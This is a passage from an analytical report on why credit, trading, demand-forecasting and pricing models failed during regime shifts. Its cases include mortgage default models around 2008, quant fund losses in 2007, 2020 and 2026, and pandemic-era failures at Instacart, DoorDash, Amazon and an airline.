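Private securitisation of mortgages collapsed around 2008, so model failures caused only by securitisation should have ended then. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested this with more than 20 million mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit and loans that banks had kept. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each year's loans and used each one to forecast defaults in every year.

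A model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for home purchases and 52% for refinancing. A model fitted to 2007 loans overpredicted 2006 defaults by 47% and 113%. Kiefer and Mayock then gave the models the actual later path of local house prices, mortgage rates and local unemployment, which they call perfect foresight. The models fitted to 2006 loans still underpredicted 2007 defaults by 12% and 32%. Roughly a third of the error remained for purchases and three fifths for refinancing, close to what Rajan and colleagues found with different loans and a different method.

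The errors continued after securitisation had largely stopped. Even with perfect foresight, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. Kiefer and Mayock therefore find securitisation an unsatisfying explanation. They propose that the recorded facts stand in for things the lender can't see, such as how borrowers expect house prices to change, and that the link between the two changes with the economy. For example, among 2007 loans, borrowers who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among 2016 purchase loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

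These results show that a credit model can fail without securitisation. They don't rule out that securitisation did harm before 2008, and changing economic conditions don't by themselves explain why low-documentation loans did so much worse than full-documentation loans in the same places.

The two papers also differ on how much history to use for training. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse by mixing data from different regimes, and recommend extra caution until enough new data have accumulated. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable. Both can be right, because a model fitted to good and bad years together will forecast something in between, which limits the largest errors but is wrong for either kind of year. A longer history also can't help with a kind of lending that none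 of the earlier years contain.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's revised its model in November 2007, when investors already owned most of the 2006 loans. It raised the model's forecast of defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% and reduced the weight on the credit score.

### Whether the scores still ranked borrowers

Jennings, FICO's chief research officer, wrote in *Credit Scores Aren't Broken, But Are Being Enhanced With New Analytics* that a 2% default rate corresponded to a FICO score of about 650 to 670 in 2005–2006 and about 710 to 720 in 2007–2008. He maintained that the score still separated good payers from bad ones throughout.

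To see what the shift would do to a lender, take the middle of each range, 660 and 715, and assume that the odds of default halve with every 40 extra points. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a default rate of 2% means odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. In 2007–2008 those odds belong to people at 715. People at 660 are 55 points lower, so their odds are

0.0204 × 2^(55/40) = 0.053

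which is a default rate of about 5%. Suppose the lender has lent $100 million for a year to people with a score of 660, charges 2 percentage points more than its own costs, and loses half the balance when someone defaults. At a 2% default rate it loses $1 million to defaults and keeps a profit of $1 million. At 5% it loses $2.5 million to defaults and ends up $0.5 million down. It could restore the old default rate on new loans by raising its cut-off to 715, but that does nothing for the loans it has already made.

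The result depends on the assumed slope. If the odds of default halved every 60 points, the new default rate would be 3.7%, and if they halved every 20 points, it would be 12%. The size of the shift is also uncertain. The FICO figures for mortgages in the Cleveland Fed commentary imply a shift of about 30 points between 2006 and 2008, which would put the default rate at 3.3% with the original slope.

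Jennings was defending his company's main product, and the same article promotes a service that adjusts cut-offs to economic forecasts. FICO has since given a similar account of the pandemic. It says borrowers at a given score became more likely to repay while stimulus payments and payment holidays held defaults down, and that repayment rates then gradually moved back toward their earlier levels. By its account, borrowers with higher scores again remained more likely to repay than those with lower scores.

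Independent researchers mostly agree about the ranking, with an important qualification. *Credit Scoring and Loan Default* (Bhardwaj and Sengupta, 2015) examined more than seven million subprime mortgages made between 2000 and 2006. It compared adjacent score groups among loans made in the same year and measured how much more often the higher group avoided default. Both groups went through the same economy, so a general rise in defaults doesn't automatically count against the score.

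Among borrowers with low scores, the raw data show that a higher score was associated with a smaller and smaller reduction in defaults over the years. This decline disappeared when Bhardwaj and Sengupta adjusted for loan terms, local unemployment and house prices. It had appeared in the raw data because lenders increasingly accepted riskier loans, such as those with smaller down payments or fewer documents, from borrowers with better scores. Suppose that borrowers with scores of 580 and 620 all once borrowed 80% of the home's value, and that 15% of the 580 group and 10% of the 620 group defaulted. Later the lender lets the 620 group borrow 95%, and the default rates become 25% for the 580 group and 24% for the 620 group. The score now appears almost useless, although the 620 group would still have defaulted less often than the 580 group on the same loan.

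So the score remained as informative as before, but it was less useful to a lender that sorted subprime applicants by score alone. Bhardwaj and Sengupta regard this as a complement to the decline in screening. In both cases, relying more heavily on the score led lenders to take risks that the score didn't measure.

The default model of Rajan and colleagues became less accurate at ranking borrowers, as well as less well calibrated. They used pseudo-R² to measure how well its forecasts explained which later loans defaulted. The figure fell from 7% in the model's training period to about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. Because the test rescales the forecasts first, uniformly low forecasts wouldn't have caused the drop. This decline doesn't contradict Bhardwaj and Sengupta, because the model combined the credit score with other inputs whose weights had gone out of date.

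Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, ran a broader test on people with all kinds of debt, using the credit files of a million US households from 2004 to 2015. They measured how well a widely used credit score ranked people by default risk with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaults had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The score's AUC averaged about 85%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

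They describe its drop in the crisis as notable, but their detailed results suggest it was small. The Gini coefficient they plot, which is twice the AUC minus 1, stayed above 0.70 until early 2011, fell to about 0.69, and later recovered to 0.72. The AUC therefore fell from just over 85% to about 84.5%. The date is also unclear, since their introduction places the drop in 2007–2009. Either way, ranking accuracy for the general population barely changed in a period when the default rate at a given score may have more than doubled.

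Albanesi and Vamossy also cite earlier work by Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal, who found that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores during the crisis. This is compatible with a stable ranking, but it means a lender could lose money on borrowers it had considered safe.

### Whether machine learning did better

Most of the models discussed so far simply add up weighted facts. A more flexible model might find patterns that hold through a shock, but the evidence is mixed. Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest on their mortgage data. Even with perfect foresight, it was typically less accurate than logistic regression on loans from other years.

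Part of that result may come from how they set up the forest. They forecast the number of defaults by counting the loans that at least 70% of the trees classified as defaults, a threshold they had tuned on loans from 2004. A threshold that gives about the right number of defaults in one year can give far too many or too few in another, even if the forest still ranks the loans well. Mortgage records also contain few inputs, and risk mostly rises or falls steadily with each, so there are few complex patterns for a forest to find.

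Albanesi and Vamossy combined a neural network with gradient boosting and gave the model 79 facts from each credit file. To account for label delay, they trained it on one quarter's files and tested it on files from two years later. For example, they trained it on files from the second quarter of 2006 to make forecasts for the second quarter of 2008. The model's AUC averaged about 91%, compared with 85% for the credit score, and its ranking of borrowers did not get worse during the crisis.

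An earlier version of *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019) reports that the model's average forecast also followed the sharp rise in defaults up to and during the crisis, and the fall afterwards. Its task was easier than the mortgage forecasting that failed, because it scored everyone with a credit file, including people who were already behind on a debt, and 85% of those in default in one quarter were still in default in the next. As the crisis spread, missed payments appeared in the files and the forecasts could rise with them. A lender deciding on a new mortgage has no payment record for that loan.

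They report that predicted and actual default rates differed by less than five percentage points in every risk group, but their table shows one exception. For a small group with good credit scores that the model classified as subprime, the predicted default rate was 33% and the actual rate was 26%. These rates are averages over 2006 to 2016, so forecasts that were too low in the crisis and too high in the recovery could partly cancel out.

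The most favourable evidence for machine learning in a shock comes from China. On 17 November 2017 the central bank published draft rules to curb shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system). Many lenders tightened their requirements, lending fell and defaults rose. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) treats this regulatory change as a natural experiment because it was largely unexpected and came from outside the lender being studied.

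The Chinese lender, a large online firm that asked to remain anonymous, made small personal loans, mostly for up to a year. It scored applicants with a decision tree that used 20 variables chosen from 300. It had credit card records and data from people's phones and online shopping, such as how often they called their families and how much they spent on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Gambacorta and colleagues obtained records of 343,976 loans made between May and September 2017 and followed repayments until October 2018. About 22% of the loans defaulted, and the lender lost an average of 13% of the amount lent per loan.

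The study compared three ways of predicting the share of each loan that the lender would lose: the lender's score alone, a linear regression on credit card information (roughly what a bank would see), and the same regression with the phone and shopping data added. The extra data improved the predictions. The models did about equally well in normal times, but after the shock the lender's score predicted losses and defaults better than either regression.

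This suggests that the method mattered as well as the data, although the regressions did not necessarily use the same 20 variables as the score. Gambacorta and colleagues think the decision tree may have been better at capturing combinations of factors that matter under stress. For example, a borrower with heavy card use and no regular salary may cope as long as other lenders will refinance the debt, and default once they stop. But a tree can learn that such a combination is risky only if it was already somewhat risky in the training data. If refinancing had always been available, the old records would have shown little risk.

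The experiment also does not show whether the score stayed calibrated. The regressions use the losses that occurred to estimate how losses vary with the score, so they mainly test whether the score sorts borrowers well. The lender raised its minimum score after the shock, much as an American lender would have had to do in 2008.

The sample is also short, covering five months of loans from one firm and a single shock, and the lender made all the loans before the shock. The study therefore tests how existing borrowers fared when credit became scarce, but provides little evidence about people who applied afterwards, who may have included those refused by other lenders. A sudden shortage of credit also differs from a long fall in house prices or a recession with mass unemployment. The lender's score had a smaller advantage for customers with a longer credit history, so a bank that has known its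 customers for years would probably gain less from the same method.

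## Automated trading losses in 2007, 2020 and 2026

Researchers could test mortgage models against millions of recorded loans, but trading funds keep their positions secret. Outsiders have to rely on public share prices, investor letters that reach the press, and totals that banks compile about their clients. These sources show fairly well when funds lost money and roughly how much, but they are much weaker evidence of whether bad forecasts or crowding caused the losses.

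### What a market-neutral fund predicts

A fund can bet against a share by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price. This is called a short position, and an ordinary purchase is a long position. A market-neutral fund holds about the same value of each, so that a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancels out. It uses models to predict which shares will do better than others and, like a bank that lends to its thousand best applicants, needs only the ranking to be right. For example, if a fund buys $100 of share A and shorts $100 of share B, and a market fall then takes A down 4% and B down 6%, the fund loses $4 on A and makes $6 on B, for a gain of $2.

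Some of these funds practise statistical arbitrage, which *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes as trading hundreds or thousands of shares, holding them for seconds to days, and betting that recent price moves will reverse. Other quantitative market-neutral funds trade more slowly and also use company accounts, earnings forecasts and economic indicators in their models. The profit on each dollar of positions is usually small, so funds borrow to hold positions worth several times their investors' money.

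The hedge against the market doesn't protect the fund when other funds with the same positions close them. If a second fund also owns A and is short B, and has to raise cash quickly, it will sell A and buy back B. Suppose A falls 3% and B rises 3% as a result. The first fund loses $6, although the market as a whole hasn't moved and nothing has changed at either company.

### August 2007, reconstructed from public prices

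On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August 2007, funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily, while share and bond markets moved relatively little and no other kind of hedge fund reported major losses. The losses continued on Thursday, when the S&P 500 fell nearly 3%, and partly reversed on Friday. The following week, newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. One Renaissance fund had lost 8.7%, and a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

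Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' models, so they simulated a simple strategy that academics had published in 1990. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The weight on share i is

w(i) = −(1/N) × (R(i) − R(m))

where N is the number of shares, R(i) is the share's return the day before and R(m) is the average return of all N shares. If three shares returned 4%, 1% and −2%, the average is 1%, so the strategy shorts the first, buys the same amount of the third and ignores the second. It makes money when yesterday's moves reverse.

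The simulated strategy lost money on the same days as the real funds. Its average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo reasoned that funds had borrowed more to make up for the lower returns. They therefore also calculated returns for a fund with $4 of long and $4 of short positions for every $1 of capital, which multiplies each gain or loss by four. The last column below shows the value of $100 invested in that fund.

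| | $1 long and $1 short per $1 of capital | $4 long and $4 short per $1 of capital | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.40 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.60 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.90 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.60 |

Khandani and Lo think at least one large market-neutral portfolio had to sell quickly, perhaps because its owner had lost money on subprime mortgages and lenders were demanding more collateral. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some then cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

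Several facts support the view that forced selling caused the losses. A crude strategy from 1990 lost money alongside the firms' secret ones, so a flaw in any one firm's algorithm can't be the main cause. The losses were also concentrated in the funds most likely to own the same shares. The strongest evidence is Friday's rebound, because forced selling distorts prices and they tend to return when it stops. If the models had been wrong about the companies, there would have been no reason for prices to return.

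The comparison with August 1998 supports the same conclusion. During that month's financial panic, Long-Term Capital Management and similar hedge funds had to sell bonds into falling markets, but the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007, investors had put far more money into such strategies and were using more borrowing.

In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for the start of the selling. They calculated returns every five minutes from about 805 million trades, made between July and September 2007, in the 1,500 companies of a broad US share index. They then simulated portfolios built on five well-known measures. Three measured how cheap a share was by comparing its price with the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two measured momentum, meaning recent growth in the share price or in earnings.

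The portfolios of cheap shares fell steadily through July, while the momentum portfolios rose. The simulations suggest that two bursts of selling followed, both starting among financial companies. The first ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August, a day before the losses that the first paper had emphasised, and lasted until 1 p.m.

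Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker, a trader who buys from people in a hurry to sell and sells to people in a hurry to buy. The simulated trader made its usual small, steady profit before and after the week of 6 August, but lost money that week because shares that had just fallen kept falling. Positions held for longer did better. They infer that market makers started to withdraw their money on 8 August, so each forced sale moved prices further than it would have in July.

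### The limits of the reconstruction

A simulation can show that forced selling would explain the losses, but a researcher would need the funds' trading records to identify the seller or prove that there was one. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". In 2007 they wrote that industry insiders already knew what had happened, but a year later they suspected that even insiders had seen only part of it. Lo was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, AlphaSimplex, so he had a business interest in concluding that the algorithms were sound. However, anyone with the share prices can repeat the calculation that shows the rebound.

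The leveraged losses also depend on how much the simulated fund is assumed to borrow. With half as much borrowing, it would have lost about 13% by Thursday evening, compared with 25% in the table. Real funds borrowed different amounts and held different shares, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate a typical fund's losses.

The funds' risk models were wrong, even if their forecasts about companies were sound. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the size of an ordinary daily move. If returns followed a bell curve, even one move of 25 standard deviations would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so several in a row mean that the estimate of an ordinary move was wrong. Rothman, a bank analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo, concluded that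 the risk models understated the danger because nobody had calibrated them for a market in which quantitative funds had become an asset class of their own.

In this report's terms, August 2007 was a brief case of concept drift. For three days, the measured traits that had identified the better shares identified the worse ones, because of what other funds owned, which no model had as an input. The reversal ended within the week, so it doesn't count as a regime change. A model refitted to those three days alone would have ranked shares the wrong way round on Friday.

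### The cost of cutting positions

Many funds reduced their positions during the week because their losses had passed every standard statistical limit. According to Khandani and Lo, this made the losses worse and caused the funds to miss part of Friday's rebound. Based on the figures in the table, a fund that held its positions would have finished the week down about 7%. One that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have finished down about 16%, and one that sold everything would have finished down 25%, before trading costs.

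*The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance, describes the managers of Medallion, the firm's fund for its own employees, arguing during the turmoil over whether to trust the models or override them and cut positions. Prices turned soon afterwards, so fully overriding the models would have been expensive.

But the managers couldn't know on Thursday that the selling was about to stop. In the simulation, two more days like Thursday would have taken the fund's loss from 25% to about 41%, and lenders might have seized its positions before then. Cutting positions protects a fund against that risk, and the cost looks too high only in hindsight. The episode is good evidence that human intervention can be costly, but it gives no reason to think that trusting the model is always right. Funds that trusted their models and failed had fewer opportunities to report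 what happened.

Agreeing on a limit in advance avoids an argument during a crisis, but it makes crowding more dangerous if many funds set similar limits.

### Renaissance in 2020

Renaissance, widely regarded as the most successful quantitative firm in the world, had three funds for outside investors that lost about 19%, 31% and 32% in 2020. In investor letters quoted in the press, the firm said that its funds had too little hedging when shares collapsed in March and too much when they recovered between April and June, because its models had "overcompensated" for the first mistake.

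This can do a lot of damage. Suppose the market falls 20% and then rises 25%, returning to its starting level.

| Share of the fund exposed to the market | Result of the fall | Result of the recovery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% throughout | −16% | +20% | +0.8% |
| 20% throughout | −4% | +5% | +0.8% |
| 80% in the fall, then 20% | −16% | +5% | −11.8% |

The fund's loss came entirely from changing its level of hedging, since either level would have been fine if the fund had kept to it. Each looked reasonable on the data available at the time, because the calm years before March justified a light hedge and the weeks after the crash justified a heavy one.

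Outsiders can't check the firm's explanation, which covers only March to June, while the losses are for the whole year. It also doesn't separate the funds' losses on hedging from those on their choice of shares. A fund that lost 32% in a year when US shares ended higher may well have lost money on both.

Medallion, meanwhile, gained 76%. The usual explanation is that it holds positions for a much shorter time than the outside funds do. This is plausible, since the holding period sets the label delay. By the end of March 2020, weeks of pandemic outcomes were available for a model that predicts the next day's prices. For a model that predicts prices three months ahead, the first outcomes of forecasts made in March arrived only in June, when the recovery was well under way.

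Still, short holding periods did not prevent losses in August 2007. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated holds its positions for one day, and the market-making trades that lost money that week lasted less than a day. If Medallion did well in 2020 only because it could adapt faster, other fast strategies should have coped better in 2007 than they did. Quick adaptation may help when market conditions change for months, but not when crowded positions unwind in a few days.

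Other differences between the funds could also explain the gap. Short-term traders often earn more when prices swing widely, as they did in 2020, because people in a hurry pay more to trade. Medallion's gain might therefore reflect market conditions more than good adaptation. Renaissance also keeps Medallion small by returning profits to its owners, so the fund's trades move prices less. And a fund that always stays close to market-neutral avoids the risk of misjudging a large hedge.

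The funds belonged to the same firm, with the same computers and research culture, so a general lack of skill can't explain the losses. To isolate the effect of the holding period, an investigator would need to compare the results of trades held briefly with those held longer within one fund, and Renaissance has never published such figures.

### Systematic funds from July to November 2026

The losses of 2026 are harder to interpret because stock pickers who relied on their own judgement lost money at the same time. Most of the published figures come from Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, or from the research firm PivotalPath. Both report averages, but for different groups of funds.

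The summer was good for most quantitative funds, despite a few bad days in late July. The press described an "unwind" that month in which Goldman's clients sold $23 billion of technology shares. But PivotalPath's index of equity quant funds gained 5.43% from July through September, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. The index gained 3.68% in September and about 1.7% in July and August combined. Market-neutral funds, which only partly overlap with quant funds, lost 1.75% over the three months, placing the quarter among their worst 3% of quarters.

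Losses were worse in October, when systematic long-short funds, which use algorithms to choose shares to buy and to short, lost 3.6% and stock pickers lost 3.5%. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that this was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. On 22 October, systematic funds fell 1.3%, their third-worst day since December 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*.

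Other estimates are lower. PivotalPath reported that market-neutral funds lost 2.48% in October, their worst October on record. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* cited a Bloomberg report that many quantitative funds lost only about 1%. All three figures may be right, since Goldman's covers its own clients who trade shares, while "quantitative funds" can include those that trade bonds, currencies and commodities. These losses were much smaller than those of August 2007. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reported that systematic funds were still up 18.7% for the year on 23 October, after their worst week since 2024.

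Results were worse in China. HedgeCo Insights' *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October’s AI Selloff* (2026) reports that one broker tracked six quantitative strategies among funds without short positions, and all six fell more than 10% in October. These losses are weak evidence about the funds' models, because a fund without short positions falls with the market. Chinese market-neutral funds, which had hedged against such a fall, lost 3% to 5%. The money in Chinese quantitative funds had more than doubled in under a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan, so crowding is a plausible cause.

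Almost all explanations for the October losses cited crowding and bad news, and hardly any blamed the models. Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and a high inflation figure raised the prospect of higher borrowing costs. Bruno Schneller, whose firm invests in hedge funds, described the result as a rapid unwinding of a crowded trade. He said in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026) that much of the industry had been trading the same theme "even when portfolios look very different on paper". Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* also mentions crowded AI positions, a reversal in shares that had been rising, and managers cutting risk.

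Some of the figures support this. The S&P 500 fell only 0.87% in October, so market exposure alone would explain a 2.48% loss only if a fund were almost three times as sensitive to the market as the index. Funds that were neutral towards the index were probably still exposed to AI shares, which fell much further. On the afternoon of 22 October, the shares that funds had shorted most heavily also came under pressure. Hedgeweek doesn't explain this, but shorts usually lose money when the shares rise, as they would if funds were rushing to close their positions.

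Stock pickers and systematic funds lost equally in 2026, which is stronger evidence that the failure was not peculiar to models. People and algorithms seem to have reached similar positions by different methods. In 2007, by contrast, the damage was almost entirely confined to funds run by computer.

Goldman's weekly figures complicate this account. Systematic funds were down 1.1% for the month on 23 October, after losing 2% that week, so they must have been slightly ahead a week earlier, when stock pickers had already lost heavily. Between 23 October and the end of the month, systematic funds lost roughly another 2.5%, while stock pickers about broke even. Stock pickers may have sold first and their selling may have spread to the systematic funds, much as Khandani and Lo think trouble in mortgages spread to share funds in 2007. Alternatively, the models may have responded badly once prices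 had changed direction. Monthly averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and Goldman may have revised its figures between the two reports.

Some quantitative funds made money throughout. Two of the Renaissance funds for outsiders, which had lost heavily in 2020, gained 6% and 4.6% in October. D.E. Shaw's main fund gained 0.7%, and Quantedge gained 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek. These results rule out a general failure of quantitative models. They are consistent with a fund's losses depending on how much its positions overlapped with other funds', but that remains a guess while the positions are secret. The results also suggest that a longer holding period is not always a handicap in a turbulent market.

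The explanation for the 2007 losses depended heavily on the rebound, and there was no equally clear rebound in 2026. Selling continued into November, and on 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4%, its sharpest drop since March 2020. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reported that hedge funds of all kinds together lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November. Prices that stay down for weeks may reflect a lasting change in what investors think AI companies are worth. If so, a model that rated those companies highly was wrong about them, regardless of how many other funds agreed.

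For one group of funds, the selling followed directly from the rules. A volatility-control fund reduces its holdings when prices swing more, typically according to

share of the fund in equities = target volatility / measured volatility

If a fund targets 10% volatility, a rise in measured volatility from 15% to 30% cuts its shareholding from 67% to 33% of its portfolio, so it sells half its shares. Funds with similar rules measure much the same rise and sell at about the same time. These funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, citing a Bloomberg report of 25 November. The models had worked as designed, and the sales probably added to the price swings that triggered them.

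Trend-following funds had built up short positions in the main US share indices. Goldman expected them to sell about another $68 billion of shares worldwide over the following five trading days, although prices had already begun to recover. The Nasdaq 100 was moving by 3% to 6% in a day, so a trend could reverse before the models detected it. A fund still short when the recovery continued at the end of November would have repeated Renaissance's 2020 mistake of holding too much protection after the market had fallen.

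## Company accounts of demand and recommendation models during the pandemic

Several retailers and online platforms publicly described how their models failed in 2020, mostly in engineers' blogs and press interviews. These accounts are good evidence that particular models failed and of what engineers tried next. They can't show how common such failures were, because each company chose whether to disclose them. Few accounts include the comparisons needed to explain why a model recovered.

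### Instacart's availability model

Instacart's model estimates how likely a shopper is to find an item in a given store, where Instacart doesn't control the stock. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement.

Instacart's engineers used a measure to check the company's predictions of whether shoppers would find an item in a store. In mid-March 2020, that measure began to fall, and it dropped from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). Customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were emptying the shelves. An item that shoppers had found every day for weeks could now be gone by the afternoon, so the same history of scans meant a lower chance of finding it, a change known as concept drift.

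The engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks of scans to at most ten days, and recalculated the probabilities every hour instead of every three hours. They also retuned the model's hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. By 9 June the measure was back to about 85%.

The measure seems to be the share of ordered items that shoppers found, since Instacart's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, reported a drop of nearly 30% in that share in *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. If so, it depends on the stores as well as the model. Suppose customers order 1,000 items and shoppers find 610, or 61%. If stores restock and shoppers find 850, the measure rises to 85% with no change in the model. It would also rise to about 85% if the shelves stayed just as empty but a better model hid 282 of the 390 missing items from the app, because customers would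 then order 718 items and shoppers would find the same 610.

That spring Instacart also began showing each retailer's purchase limits in the app, removed out-of-stock items from search results and marked items that were likely to have run out. Its engineers would have had to compare the old and new models on the same orders to isolate the effect of retraining, and neither Vanian nor Schaaf reports such a test.

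The evidence that Instacart's item availability model failed is stronger than the evidence for what caused its recovery. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, written by the company's engineers in 2023, reports that the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened. Empty shelves alone would not show that the model was wrong, because it could have correctly given most items a low probability of being in stock.

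They also described responding without retraining, by raising the threshold for offering an item while the model catches up. They can set the threshold separately for each retailer, location and product category, so they could hide more toilet paper without hiding more bread. Raising the threshold helps only if the model ranks items correctly, giving lower probabilities to those more likely to be missing.

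In July 2023 Instacart described a replacement for the ten-day window that combines an item's typical availability over 7 to 180 days, how far its availability has recently departed from that level, and its latest scan. Most items in the catalogue have few or no recent scans, so a short window is useless for them. Shoppers may look for organic bananas often enough in one store to give a reliable estimate within a week, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of scans from stores across the country. Instacart says the new model did better in a live experiment but gives no accuracy figures.

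### A longer window at DoorDash

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, found that its demand model needed more old data. The model uses gradient boosting to forecast orders in each region for each half hour, so that the company can attract enough drivers. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) explains that the model had learned that people eat out more between March and May, so it severely underpredicted orders when restaurants closed their dining rooms.

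Its performance then partly recovered before the engineers built a new version. Part of Instacart's recovery, which followed a set of fixes, might therefore also have happened without them.

Cai, an engineering intern at DoorDash, tried giving less weight to data from before the pandemic and, separately, to the volatile first weeks of restrictions. Neither helped, and some of the changes made the forecasts worse. Extending the training window from eight weeks to a full year improved them significantly.

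DoorDash wants its forecasts to exceed actual orders a certain share of the time, because a shortage of drivers delays meals and a surplus leaves drivers without work. In a three-week test, the old model kept that share within the target range 67% of the time and the new one 95%. If DoorDash counted by day, that is 14 and 20 days out of 21, a small sample. The new model also had other improvements, such as a day-of-week input, so the longer window doesn't account for the whole gain.

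Old data could help because the model's inputs included recent orders. Suppose a model has learned from old data that orders on a Friday evening are usually 2% higher than on the Friday before. If orders suddenly double, the model fails to predict the jump, but a week later it starts from the doubled figure and is nearly right again, with no retraining. A year of data can improve its estimates of that 2% growth and of how Fridays differ from Tuesdays.

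A model therefore has two windows: the period its training cases come from and the period its inputs cover. Schaaf said that Instacart's model had "looked back" 30 days and now looked back a week or even three days. This could refer to either window. The two companies' results may not conflict, since a firm can shorten the input window and still train on a long history.

### Staff forecasts, and firms that had to wait

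Amazon uses a neural network to forecast what share of scheduled hours its warehouse staff will work. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) reports that retraining the network every week reduced its error by 3.9% on average. The automatic system was also 0.18% more accurate than one in which planners could override the forecasts.

Amazon's attendance forecasting system treats a figure as missing if it differs from the forecast by more than a set amount. When one warehouse closed for a week, this filter kept the false zeros out of the model and reduced its average error from 0.19 to 0.04, on a scale where full attendance is 1. But the first figures from a lasting shock such as a pandemic look much like those from a closure, so the filter could discard the data the model most needs. The system therefore stops filtering if the unusual figures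 continue for too long, on the assumption that the change is real. Staff then have to flag any long disruption that the model should ignore.

Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues wrote during the first months of the pandemic that human experts were outperforming automated systems. They gave no figures for this claim, so it is less certain than their result for normal times.

A practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) recalled knowing that the data had changed but having to wait because there was too little new data to fit a model. A year into the pandemic, Dan Simion of the consultancy Capgemini told VentureBeat that clients were still struggling. One was a frozen-food company whose sales had risen everywhere at first and then diverged as some American states reopened sooner than others. Simion named no clients and gave no error rates, and Capgemini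 sells help with such problems. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that French electricity forecasts also did badly during the lockdown.

Some demand models did not get worse during the pandemic. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) tested forecasting methods on past product sales in Bosnia and Herzegovina. For the most popular items, the forecasts were slightly better in the first twelve months of the pandemic than in the twelve months before. The paper attributes this mainly to the longer sales history available for training. A yearly average could hide some very bad weeks in the spring, and forecasts for less popular items may have been worse. Still, firms whose forecasts stayed accurate had little reason to write about them,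 so successes are probably underreported.

### A pricing model that lost its ranking

An international airline used a model to price optional extras by predicting how likely each customer was to buy one. Its developers trained it on data from March to December 2019. Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, report that its AUC fell from 75% in training to 50% in use. An AUC of 50% means the model ranked customers no better than chance, so rescaling its probabilities would not have helped.

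The developers had tested the model thoroughly with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data for testing. Unlike an out-of-time test, which uses data from after the training period, this couldn't show how the model would perform in later conditions.

The change first appeared in the number of days between a booking request and departure. Customers had stopped booking far ahead because they didn't know whether they could travel. Garg and colleagues then examined five inputs with two methods and found all five had shifted. People were also travelling alone more often, buying more one-way tickets and taking shorter flights.

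Fast Generalized Subset Scan, the method used to look for covariate shift, measures how unusual each value in a new booking would have been in the old data, then searches for groups of bookings with more unusual values than chance would produce. It does not require outcome data, so an airline could run it as soon as a batch of new requests arrived.

To look for concept drift, they used causal forests, which are sets of decision trees built to estimate the effect of a treatment on different kinds of people. Garg and colleagues treated the pandemic as the treatment and estimated

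τ(x) = P(purchase | x, pandemic) − P(purchase | x, before)

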